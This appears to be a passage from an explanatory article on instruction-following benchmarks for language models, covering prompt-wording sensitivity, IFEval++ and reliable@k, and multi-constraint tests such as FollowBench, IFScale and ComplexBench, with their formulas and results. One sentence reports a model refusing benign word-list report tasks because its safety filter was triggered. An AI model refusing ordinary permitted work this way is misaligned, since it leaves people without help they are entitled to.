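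That last figure overstates the disagreement, because two hundred wordings make nearly 20,000 pairs and the worst pair will look bad partly by chance. A fairer summary is Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all the wordings together, from 0 for no agreement to 1 when every wording ranks the models identically. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the language exercises, where the rankings were shaky, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder BIG-bench tasks, where they were fairly stable.

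Mizrahi and colleagues recommend scoring every model over many wordings and choosing the summary to suit the use. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product needs the maximum, M, the accuracy with the model's best wording. Someone comparing general assistants needs the average, A. For a product in which users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

C = M × [1 − (M − A)]

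On a task about rhymes, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 at most and 0.17 on average, so C is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A developer who had found the right wording would think the model was decent, but most users would not.

Some benchmark builders now test several wordings of the same request. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, includes a run with up to ten versions of each question. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how unusual a model's invented creatures are, compared six wordings of its prompt. Rank correlations between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model gave only ten responses per new wording, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

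### Whether the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A new wording may lead a model to give the right answer in an unexpected form, which an exact-match scorer marks wrong. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and, where possible, scored the results with both the usual automatic rules and a model judge.

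On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under the usual rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under those rules and half a point with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under the rules to 0.92 with the judge. These results weaken some of the earlier evidence, because Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on the BIG-bench tasks.

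It doesn't remove the problem, though. Hua and colleagues also had one model answer 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and had people grade the answers. On 73% of questions, the verdict was the same for all 12 templates. On the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template, even though its average score barely changed.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy, yet it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. An average over wordings would not show this, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

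The scoring objection is weaker for IFEval-style constraints. A 390-word post fails a 400-word minimum however lenient the judge is. The objection still applies to constraints that require an exact phrase, as with the postscript that failed because the model put it in bold.

### How Dong and colleagues built IFEval++

IFEval++, which Dong and colleagues published in December 2025, includes ten versions of each item. They began with a pilot in which they replaced the word limit in 48 IFEval prompts with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, combining each number with "at least", "at most" and "around" to make 10,944 prompts.

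Qwen3-8B's results fluctuated between neighbouring values. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. Any post that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the second request can't be harder. The failures must occur because the model writes a different answer after a trivial change in the prompt. The instability was worst for "around", and it also affected the larger Qwen3-32B.

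Dong and colleagues then generalised the idea to what they call cousin prompts, versions of one request that differ slightly in wording, an added condition or a changed value. A language model writes them by three methods. Their own example is the sleep prompt:

| Method | The sleep request becomes | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A request for a blog-style article on the best sleep strategies, at least 400 words long | Applies the old limit |
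| Distractor | The original request, plus plain text with one blank line between paragraphs | Applies the old limit and ignores the layout |
| Reconfiguration | The original request with "around 450 words" | Applies the new relation and value |

A distractor here is an extra constraint that is compatible with the others and doesn't count towards the score. For example, if the distractor is about spacing and the scored constraint is about length, an answer with the wrong spacing still passes if it is long enough. A new failure therefore means that the model missed a constraint it had met before the distractor was added. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses a related design. It adds constraints that don't change the goal of a task and measures whether the model still completes the task.

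Reconfiguration depends on whether the constraint has a value to adjust. If it does, the rewriting model changes that value and updates the stored record. Some constraints, such as JSON output, have no such value, so the model changes the task and keeps the constraint.

Automatic rewriting produces faulty items, so GPT-5-mini checks every cousin prompt against its stored values and the source code of the checking functions. The code lets it compare the prompt's instructions with what the program will grade. It looks for unclear requests, conditions the program can't verify, mismatches between the prompt and the stored values, and combinations that no answer could satisfy. Generation and checking continue until each item has three valid prompts from each method. With the original, that makes ten prompts per item and 5,410 in all.

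To test the check, Dong and colleagues had a model plant errors in prompts. GPT-5-mini caught 898 of 900 while they were still refining its instructions, and 2,997 of 3,000 in a later set. These rates are high, but errors that a model plants are probably easier to spot than the ones it makes by accident.

### The reliable@k measure

The score for an item is all or nothing. Let pⱼ be 1 if the answer to the j-th prompt passes IFEval's strict check on every constraint, and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for k prompts:

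reliable@k = 1 if p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ = k, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average over all 541 items. With k = 1, each item has only its original prompt, so the score is ordinary IFEval accuracy.

Reliable@10 depends on how failures are spread across items as well as how many there are. Suppose one model fails one of the ten prompts for every item, and another fails all ten prompts for a tenth of the items. Both pass 90% of prompts, but the first scores zero on reliable@10 and the second scores 90%.

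The two models are equally likely to fail someone who asks once, in their own words. The difference matters to a company that has tested a request and wants to promise that customers who word it differently will also get what they asked for. The company could never make that promise with the first model, but could make it for nine requests in ten with the second. So reliable@10 measures something useful, but the chance that an ordinary user gets a good answer is the share of prompts passed.

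The all-or-nothing rule also makes the benchmark very sensitive to faulty items. Mizrahi and colleagues found that rankings by average score hardly changed when they left in the bad wordings, which were 10% to 16% of the total. Under reliable@10, however, a single impossible prompt makes a model fail the whole item. If 2.7% of the cousin prompts were impossible, scattered at random, a perfect model would score 78%, which is about what GPT-5 scored. There is no evidence that the true rate is that high.

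### What the 46 models scored

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, none newer than September 2025. Each reliable@4 column in the table covers the original prompt and the three cousins made by one method:

| Model | IFEval | Rephrasing (reliable@4) | Distractors (reliable@4) | Reconfiguration (reliable@4) | All ten (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
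| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 lost the smallest share of its original score and Qwen3 0.6B the largest, 61.8%. GPT-5 passed the original IFEval prompt on 519 items and all ten prompts on 424. On the other 95, it failed at least one close variant of the original prompt.

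This works quite well for making a saturated benchmark useful again. The top five reliable@10 scores span 7.4 points (78.4 to 71.0), while the top five IFEval scores span 2.6. Treating items as independent, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors on reliable@10, compared with 1.9 on IFEval. The ranking also changes, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th among open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10, so the new score isn't just the old one on a stricter scale.

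Of the three methods, rewording alone causes the smallest drop for all five models in the table. GPT-5 lost 30 items to rewording, 39 to reconfiguration and 51 to distractors. Only rewording keeps the request the same. A distractor adds an ungraded condition for the model to plan around, and reconfiguration can make the item itself harder. The sleep example changes from "at least", which a long answer easily satisfies, to "around", which was the least stable relation in the pilot, and the rewriting model is instructed to choose more challenging values. GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 78.4% therefore does not measure how much it depends on phrasing.

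### How much of the drop comes from wording

Some of the fall would happen even if wording made no difference, because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and the results were independent, it would pass all ten on 0.959¹⁰ of the items, or about 66%. Its actual score is 12 points higher. At the other extreme, if it failed the same 22 items every time and always passed the rest, it would score 95.9%.

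The true figure lies between the two, so GPT-5's failures cluster on certain items. Failures depend partly on the kind of constraint. Across six of the stronger models, average accuracy on prompts that require a title was 99.1%, and the models passed all ten versions of 96.0% of those items. On prompts that require an answer entirely in capital letters, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%.

Clustering makes the drop hard to interpret. A model unaffected by wording might always pass three quarters of the items and have an 84% chance of passing each of the others on any attempt. It would average 96% on a single attempt and pass ten attempts in a row on about 79% of items. Those are almost exactly GPT-5's two scores, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that changing the prompts hurt its performance.

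Repeating one identical prompt helps to separate these explanations. A measure called pass^k counts an item only if the model passes k independent runs of the same prompt, so it picks up random variation in the model's answers. Reliable@k uses k different prompts. Dong and colleagues compared the two for four open models:

| Model | One attempt | Same prompt ten times | Ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
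| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Repetition alone lowers scores by more than half as much as cousin prompts do for the three Qwen models, and by less than a third as much for Llama. Changing the prompts is associated with a further loss of 12 to 18 points for every model, which is good evidence that small changes matter beyond random variation.

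It still measures more than wording, because the ten cousins include distractors and changed values. The sampling also differs. The repeated runs used a temperature of 1, which makes answers vary at random, while the cousin prompts used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word fragment. Some of the random variation in the middle column may therefore be missing from the last one, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate.

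A proper control would start with rewordings only. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) says that prompt variants are comparable only if they share the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Rewording can keep all of these constant, but distractors and reconfiguration do not.

The tester would then write ten rewordings of each item and run each one ten times, all at the same temperature. The effect of wording is the difference between how often the model passes all ten runs of a single wording and how often it passes all ten when each wording is run once. Every wording needs repeated runs, not just the original, because models may have seen IFEval's own prompts in training, which would make them easier.

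The same grid can also be used to divide the variation in results into parts due to the item, the change in the prompt and the individual run, as *Brittlebench* (2026) does. If the prompt's share still includes random variation between runs, it is only an upper limit on the effect of the prompt change.

Random variation between runs can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) traced 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt and 11% to differences between runs of the same model. For fluency, the prompt accounted for 4% and differences between runs for 34%. Creative tasks are very different from keeping to a word limit, but these results show that a single run per prompt could easily mislead.

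A builder can also make the test harder by raising k. In an experiment with rewordings only, Dong and colleagues found that scores kept falling until k reached about 16. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini had similar scores with few prompts, but the gap widened as prompts were added. Raising k takes little effort because nobody has to invent a harder request, but some of the added difficulty again comes from repetition.

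### Second attempts and training on cousins

A model that fails a cousin prompt may lack the ability or may just use it unreliably. Dong and colleagues let models write several answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any answer met the constraints. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model on a single attempt. The gains levelled off at about 12 attempts. The small model could therefore meet many of the requests it had originally failed, which fits the view that the test measures dependability. In practice, the method needs a reliable way to recognise a good answer, such as a checking program.

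More reasoning before the answer also usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, though it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Telling a model that it was highly skilled at following instructions did not help. Asking it to adapt to a particular kind of user, such as a finance manager, sometimes lowered reliable@10, by up to 8.2%, although the request itself was unchanged.

Dong and colleagues also had success training Qwen 2.5 7B on about 6,600 cousin prompts. Its reliable@10 score rose from 34.8 to above 45, while training on ordinary requests slightly lowered it. But they made the training prompts from the same 541 IFEval items as the test prompts and removed only exact matches, so a version of the sleep request with one word changed could have stayed in. The improvement may be real, but to show that the model had become dependable in general, they would need to test it on cousins of requests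 that weren't used in training.

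## Adding more constraints to one request

A benchmark builder can make a request harder by adding constraints, because a model that can meet each constraint alone may still miss one when it has to meet them all at once. Rewording the request leaves it about as demanding as before.

The argument for testing this way is that real prompts contain many constraints. A company that builds a product on a language model writes rules about tone, format and safety into the prompt, and the list tends to grow. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), the average instruction has 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, whereas Zhou and colleagues added at most three constraints to each IFEval request. If the number of constraints is what makes real prompts hard to follow, a harder benchmark should have more of them.

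### One more constraint at each level

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, start from a plain request and add constraints one at a time. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five added constraints. Each version is a separate test item, and its level is the number of constraints added. The 820 items cover more than 50 kinds of language task and five types of constraint:

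- Content constraints narrow the subject, as with the films.
- Situation constraints add background. A question about working productively from home gains a pandemic, and then a small child.
- Style constraints might ask for an answer in the manner of Shakespeare, then for some humour as well.
- Format constraints might ask for a table with two named columns, then limit each explanation to 20 words.
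- Example constraints show the model solved problems to imitate, with one more misleading example at each level.

Another group of items mixes the constraint types. For many items, a language model generated candidates for the next constraint, and people selected or corrected them. Two annotators then checked every item, and a third settled disagreements.

The steps between levels are not always the same size, because each can add a different kind of information. "Before 1990" is a requirement that an answer can plainly break, a mention of a small child is a fact that a good answer should take into account, and a misleading example is something to ignore.

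Short programs check the closed questions, and GPT-4 judges the open ones. GPT-4 receives every earlier version of the request so that it can identify the constraint added at each level. On 100 sampled cases, its verdicts matched those of human experts 88% of the time with the earlier versions and 79% without them. The experts agreed with one another in 85% of cases.

Besides the all-constraints and per-constraint pass rates, Jiang and colleagues report how many levels a model passes before its first failure. For each original request, let L be the highest level for which the model passes that level and every level below it, or 0 if it fails level 1. With g original requests, the score, called consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), is:

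CSL = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_g) / g

A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the film request gets L = 2. These are some of the results for the 13 models tested, all from 2023:

| Model | All constraints, level 1 | All constraints, level 3 | All constraints, level 5 | Per constraint, level 5 | CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.7 | 70.8 | 61.9 | 72.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 2.9 |
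| Llama 2 70B | 59.9 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 53.2 | 2.1 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 60.9 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 45.0 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 met all five constraints on 61.9% of the level-5 items. Its 3.3 in the last column is an average over requests on which it never failed and others on which it failed at level 1. Jiang and colleagues read too much into this average when they conclude that even the best models could follow only about three constraints.

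The failures were also erratic. GPT-4's all-constraints rate rose from 70.8% at level 3 to 73.9% at level 4, and its failures at one level carried over to higher levels only 42.2% of the time. Any list of films that meets four constraints also meets the first three, so a model that fails level 3 but passes level 4 could have passed both. Some of these failures look more like the unreliability that cousin prompts expose than a limit on how many constraints the model can handle.

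### Counting the requirements a request already has

A builder can instead write natural requests and count what they ask for. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 requests into 2,250 yes/no questions, which serve as rubric items. One request asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, and then a two-sentence summary. Each review must open with "CUSTOMER" and a number. The request yields eight questions, such as whether each review is just one sentence long, which is answered "no" if even one review has two sentences.

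The 252 requests in the Easy Set come from an existing collection and have an average of 2.7 requirements each. Qin and colleagues created the 248 requests in the Hard Set, which have an average of 6.3 requirements each. One expert wrote each request and its questions, and a second had to agree that the request sounded natural and that each question was clear and could not be split into smaller ones.

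Let mᵢ be the number of questions for request i, and let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to its j-th question is yes and 0 if it is no. The score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), is:

DRFR = (sum of all rᵢⱼ) / (sum of all mᵢ)

This score is a per-constraint pass rate across the whole benchmark, so a request with eight questions counts four times as much as one with two. A model that missed exactly one requirement in every Hard Set request would still score 84% on that set.

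Splitting the requests into yes/no questions made human grading more consistent. Three experts graded answers to 50 requests, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. Their agreement about which model had done better was 0.28 with the overall marks and 0.53 with the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4, used as a judge, matched 89% of the experts' majority verdicts and cost $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts.

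Adding more requirements to a request did not always lower the share that a model met. GPT-4 met 90.1% of the requirements in the Easy Set and 89.1% in the Hard Set. Vicuna 13B, a small open model, fell from 86.1% to 75.0%, but Claude 2.1 rose from 82.9% to 87.9%. The Easy Set has difficult requirements too, such as that a questionnaire be "helpful", which graders can interpret in different ways.

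### Drawing constraints that fit together

Writing hundreds of such requests by hand is slow. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, automate most of the work:

1. Take a request from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users have shared.
2. Pick at random a category that the request does not yet cover (content, format, language or length), and have GPT-4o add one or two constraints from it.
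3. Check that the new constraints really appear in the text and that none of them conflict. Discard the request if either check fails.
4. Repeat until the request covers all four categories, keeping the version from each round.
5. Rewrite each version so that it lists the constraints point by point, works them into the sentences, or illustrates them with three solved examples.

People then reviewed the items, each of which has its own Python checking code. Of the resulting 9,106 items, 1,200 form the test and the rest are for training.

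Step 3 rejects, for example, a request for text entirely in lowercase that must also contain uppercase words. When the constraints come from templates, as in IFEval, the builder also has to draw the values, and sometimes only the values clash. Suppose a builder stacks constraints on the sleep post until it has four:

| Constraints so far | Next draw | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 400 words | Keep |
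| 1 | Exactly five paragraphs | Keep |
| 2 | Lowercase letters only | Keep |
| 3 | At least three words in capitals | Reject, because it contradicts the lowercase rule |
| 3 | At most 60 words in any paragraph | Reject, because five such paragraphs hold only 300 words |
| 3 | At most 100 words in any paragraph | Keep |

A post can't have exactly five paragraphs, at least 400 words, and at most 60 words per paragraph, although any two of these constraints are compatible. A list of forbidden pairs would miss this conflict, so a solvability filter has to check the whole set of constraints, including their values. Some benchmark builders rely on lists of forbidden pairs. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) stacks up to ten constraints in its ManyIFEval benchmark, and Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that the benchmark's builders mapped the conflicts among 15 kinds of constraint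 and combined only compatible ones.

Constraints that pass the check can still affect one another. "At least 400 words" was easy to meet on its own, but with the 100-word limit, the post must be between 400 and 500 words. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, therefore treat conflict as a matter of degree and give each set of instructions a conflict score.

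MulDimIF has four difficulty levels, which depend on how many categories an item covers. The average is over the 18 models tested:

| Level | Categories | Constraints | Average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1–2 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 64.7 |
| II | 2 | 2–4 | 62.7 | 71.7 | 40.7 |
| III | 3 | 3–6 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 27.3 |
| IV | 4 | 4–8 | 36.8 | 55.0 | 12.0 |

Scores fall steeply at higher levels, but the number and variety of constraints rise together, and the ranges overlap so much that an item with four constraints can belong to level II, III or IV. The mix of constraint categories changes too. Every level IV item includes a constraint on the answer's language, and GPT-3.5 Turbo met only 43% of those, which partly explains its score of 15.3% at level IV.

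Scores also depended on how the request presented its constraints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 72.5% when solved examples illustrated the constraints, 69.0% when the request listed them, and 61.0% when they were part of the running text. People often write their constraints into ordinary sentences, so a benchmark that always lists them may be easier than real use.

### Several tasks in one request

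*EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) increases the number of tasks as well as the number of constraints. Its 1,000 items average about eight tasks and 74 constraints each. An item might supply a conversation and ask the model to classify its mood, extract the names, write a reply and check a fact, with roughly nine constraints on each task. Some tasks depend on the results of earlier ones.

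The sources are real two-person dialogues, group conversations written by a language model, and plain texts from earlier benchmarks, including ComplexBench, which is known for constraints that depend on one another. A model expands each source into a series of tasks, then adds constraints on content, situation, style and format. Another model looks for contradictions and impossible tasks and repairs what it can. Three annotators then make the final corrections. Most items are in Chinese.

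GPT-4o, which also served as the judge, met 65.2% of the constraints on the plain-text items and fully completed 24.8% of the tasks. Qwen 2.5 72B met more constraints, 75.7%, but completed fewer tasks, 19.8%. GPT-4o's misses were evidently concentrated in fewer tasks, while Qwen's were spread out. (The printed formula for task completion also divides by the number of constraints, which would cap the score at around 11%, so that part is presumably a misprint.)

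Almost no model satisfied every constraint in an item. On the 450 two-person dialogues, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each did so twice, GPT-4o did so once, and the others never did. With so many constraints, judging errors alone could produce such a result. If the judge independently had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each satisfied constraint, a perfect answer to a 74-constraint item would pass about 2% of the time. Zou and colleagues found substantial but imperfect agreement between GPT-4o and human graders (about 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When nearly every model scores zero, the all-constraints rate also separates them no better than a saturated test does.

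### Hundreds of rules of one kind

A builder can reach even larger numbers of constraints, without a model judge grading each one, by repeating one simple kind of constraint. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, in which a model must write a business report that includes every word on a given list. The lists range from 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10. Each word is a separate instruction and must appear exactly as given, so "accountable" does not count for "accountability".

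The words come from annual reports that American companies file with the financial regulator. Jaroslawicz and colleagues used a model to extract candidate terms, then removed duplicates, rare words and words with very similar meanings. They kept the 500 that were hardest for a small language model to predict. For each list length, they drew five random lists, balanced for difficulty. If a model refused, returned a bare list of words or wrote an incoherent report, they ran the prompt again.

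The score is the share of required words that appear in the report. The best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of the 500 words. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three shapes of decline:

| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 | Threshold |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 | Threshold |
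| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 | Linear |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 | Linear |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 | Exponential |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 | Exponential |

In threshold decline, a model's score stays nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then drops faster. In linear decline, the score falls steadily. In exponential decline, it falls sharply at first and then flattens, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues take as a sign of a lower limit between 7% and 15%.

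Converting the percentages to word counts suggests another reading of the exponential group. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 words from a list of 50, 43 from a list of 100, 42 from 250 and 43 from 500. Its response time stayed at around ten seconds for every list, so it was probably writing a report of about the same length each time and including as many of the words as would fit. If so, its score has no lower limit above zero and would halve again with 1,000 words.

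Effort affects the stronger models too. The reasoning model o4-mini included about 217 words from a list of 250 but only 172 from a list of 500, and its response time fell from 436 seconds to 29. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens, so about one word in three had to be a required one. IFScale therefore measures both how long a report a model writes and how well it keeps track of a list.

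The pattern of errors is more direct evidence that models lose instructions. On long lists, models left words out far more often than they used a wrong form. When the list had around 150 to 200 words, most models also missed words from the last third more often than from the first. Near 500 words, they missed words more evenly across the list.

The original range soon became too easy for newer models. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, reran the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models behaved much as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave out words at about 750 and left out nearly half when given 2,000.

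Many failures on very long lists had little to do with forgetting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists because its safety filter reacted to combinations of words, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 sometimes replied that the report would not fit. Arize's title is also broader than its evidence, which covers only whether models included the listed words.

A stricter test from July 2026 found a much lower limit. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules are always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others require or forbid particular words. The score is the share of essays that break no rule at all:

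| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

At 120 and 160 rules, every score was zero. Scores collapsed whether the rules were written as a bulleted list, plain lines, prose or a table. Moving the rules from the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) to the user's message changed the share of rules met at 160 by up to 8.7 points, raising it for some models and lowering it for others.

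Much of the contrast with Arize's results comes from the scoring, because an essay that follows 79 of 80 rules counts as a failure here but would score 98.8% on IFScale. Strict scoring may not explain all of it, though, because Eliav reports that the collapse by 80 rules also appears when only the five permanent rules count, and their number never changes. One possible reason is that an essay of a set length must fit more and more required words.

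The permanent rules make up half of the list at 10 rules and 3% at 160, so the average rule becomes easier as the list grows. A pooled per-constraint rate would mix that change with any effect of the number of rules, so Eliav prefers the share of perfect essays. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* also varies the number of constraints and checks them all by program.

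### Why the counts do not form one scale

These tests are all about "more constraints", but they don't measure the same ability:

| Test | Conditions per item | Main score | What it chiefly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | 1 to 5 added | Items with every constraint met; levels passed in a row | Range of constraint types |
| InFoBench | 2.7 or 6.3 on average | Share of requirements met | Range of types in natural requests |
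| MulDimIF | 1 to 8 | Accuracy at each level | Range and number together |
| EIFBench | About 74, over eight tasks | Shares of constraints met and tasks completed | Capacity to organise a long answer in parts |
| IFScale | 10 to 500 words | Share of words included | Retention of a long list |
| Eliav's essays | 10 to 160 | Share of essays with no errors | Retention without a single slip |

In IFEval's terms, an IFScale prompt has one kind of constraint, applied to up to 500 words that the response must include. A model can place these words one at a time, with "customer" in one sentence and "revenue" in the next, but it has to handle a formal tone, a word limit and a fixed number of paragraphs together because each applies to the whole text. A model might include all 500 words and still handle five varied constraints poorly, or the reverse.

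Single constraints also differ greatly in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o always included a title when that was the only constraint, but when the only constraint was a specific number of characters, it succeeded just 62% of the time. That is lower than its success rate per word on IFScale, where it included 82.8% of the words from a list of 50. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a similar spread for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which avoided forbidden keywords 99.6% of the time but hit a target range on a readability formula only 60.2% of the time.

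Benchmark builders disagree on what counts as a constraint, so the same request could have a different number of constraints in each benchmark. FollowBench counts no constraints in "Recommend 5 films to me", although the request sets both a number and a subject. For one request, InFoBench counts whether the text includes hotel reviews at all as one of eight requirements. When choosing seed requests for XIFBench, Li and colleagues counted "a short story about a detective" as two constraints, and they rejected any request with more than five to leave room for additions.

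Kutomanov tried to define a unit that would make the counts comparable. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which says to replace one word with another. The rules are equally simple and cannot conflict, and a program can determine the correct word at every position. Across about 640,000 replacements, GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. On IFScale, the same model included 94.0% of the required words when given 10 and 65.6% when given 50, so it was already below 95% with 10 instructions.

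The number of instructions a single model can follow therefore depends on what they ask for, even when they are very simple. Kutomanov's unit is the cleanest measure of retention among these tests, but it removes everything that makes a request useful, including a task.

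## Linking constraints by order, condition and place in the answer

A flat list of constraints applies in full to every answer, but many real specifications don't work like that. A company might tell its support assistant to apologise before explaining the refund rules, to leave those rules out for customers abroad, and to put the case number only in the subject line. Each instruction is easy to carry out, but it is harder to work out which ones apply to a given message, in what order, and to which part of the reply. Some benchmark builders therefore make a test harder by linking its constraints, even if there are only a few.

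Linked constraints also need different scoring. Suppose a prompt asks for a post about sleep that ends with a paragraph in capitals if it mentions coffee and with a question if it doesn't. A checker that required both endings would fail correct answers.

### Order and conditions in ComplexBench

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 requests written in Chinese and then translated into English. Its items combine constraints in four ways:

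- **And:** all the constraints apply at once, as when a summary must use bullet points and stay within 100 words.
- **Chain:** the model completes several tasks in order, each with its own constraints.
- **Selection:** the model checks a condition and follows only the matching branch.
- **Nested:** one structure contains another. For example, if a customer's comment is negative, the model looks for the reason, and what it does next depends on whether the reason is the product.

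Wen and colleagues looked for such requests among 300 from individual users and 300 from businesses, all taken from a chat service with over a million daily users. The individuals' requests were fairly simple, while the business requests included conditions and nested structures that earlier benchmarks rarely covered.

Twelve students wrote the items by making existing requests more complex. Other annotators checked that each new request was clear and had at least one reasonable answer, and that every constraint made a real difference to the output. In the first drafts, when there were two branches, the correct one came first about 70% of the time, so a model could have scored well by always taking the first branch. The team then changed the conditions so that each position was correct equally often.

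### Scoring a step that depends on a failed one

One item asks the model to introduce the *Mona Lisa*. The model must first describe the painting within 100 words. If the painting contains an animal, the model must then describe the animal in Chinese. If not, it must give the year of creation, the background and the painting's impact, in that order.

Ten yes/no questions cover this request, and some depend on others. Let r(q) be 1 if the answer to question q is yes and 0 if it is no, and let Dep(q) be the set of questions that q depends on. The adjusted result is:

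r′(q) = r(q) × the product of r(p) for every p in Dep(q)

A "no" therefore cancels every later "yes" that depends on it. Suppose a model describes the painting well and recognises that it has no animal, but skips the year and goes straight to the background:

| Question, shortened | Depends on | Judged alone | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describes the painting first | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The description is accurate | – | Yes | Yes |
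| 3. It is under 100 words | – | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Recognises that there is no animal | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Gives the year next | 1, 4 | No | No |
| 6. The year is correct | 1, 4 | No | No |
| 7. Gives the background after the year | 1, 4, 5 | No | No |
| 8. The background is accurate | 1, 4, 5 | Yes | No |
| 9. Ends with the impact | 1, 4, 5, 7 | Yes | No |
| 10. The impact is accurate | 1, 4, 5, 7 | Yes | No |

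The answer's score falls from seven points to four. If the model had given a wrong year instead, the answer would have scored nine, because no other question depends on question 6. Yet most readers would surely prefer a missing date to a false one.

The rule makes more sense when a later step uses the result of an earlier one. For instance, another item asks for an example of how people benefit from continuous learning, then for an article refuting that example. The article can't be written without the example. By contrast, an account of the *Mona Lisa*'s background is just as useful without the date.

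Human preferences modestly support the dependency rule. Wen and colleagues asked annotators to compare 500 pairs of answers. The scores matched the annotators' preferences on 61.4% of pairs with the rule and 57.4% without it, a difference of 20 pairs.

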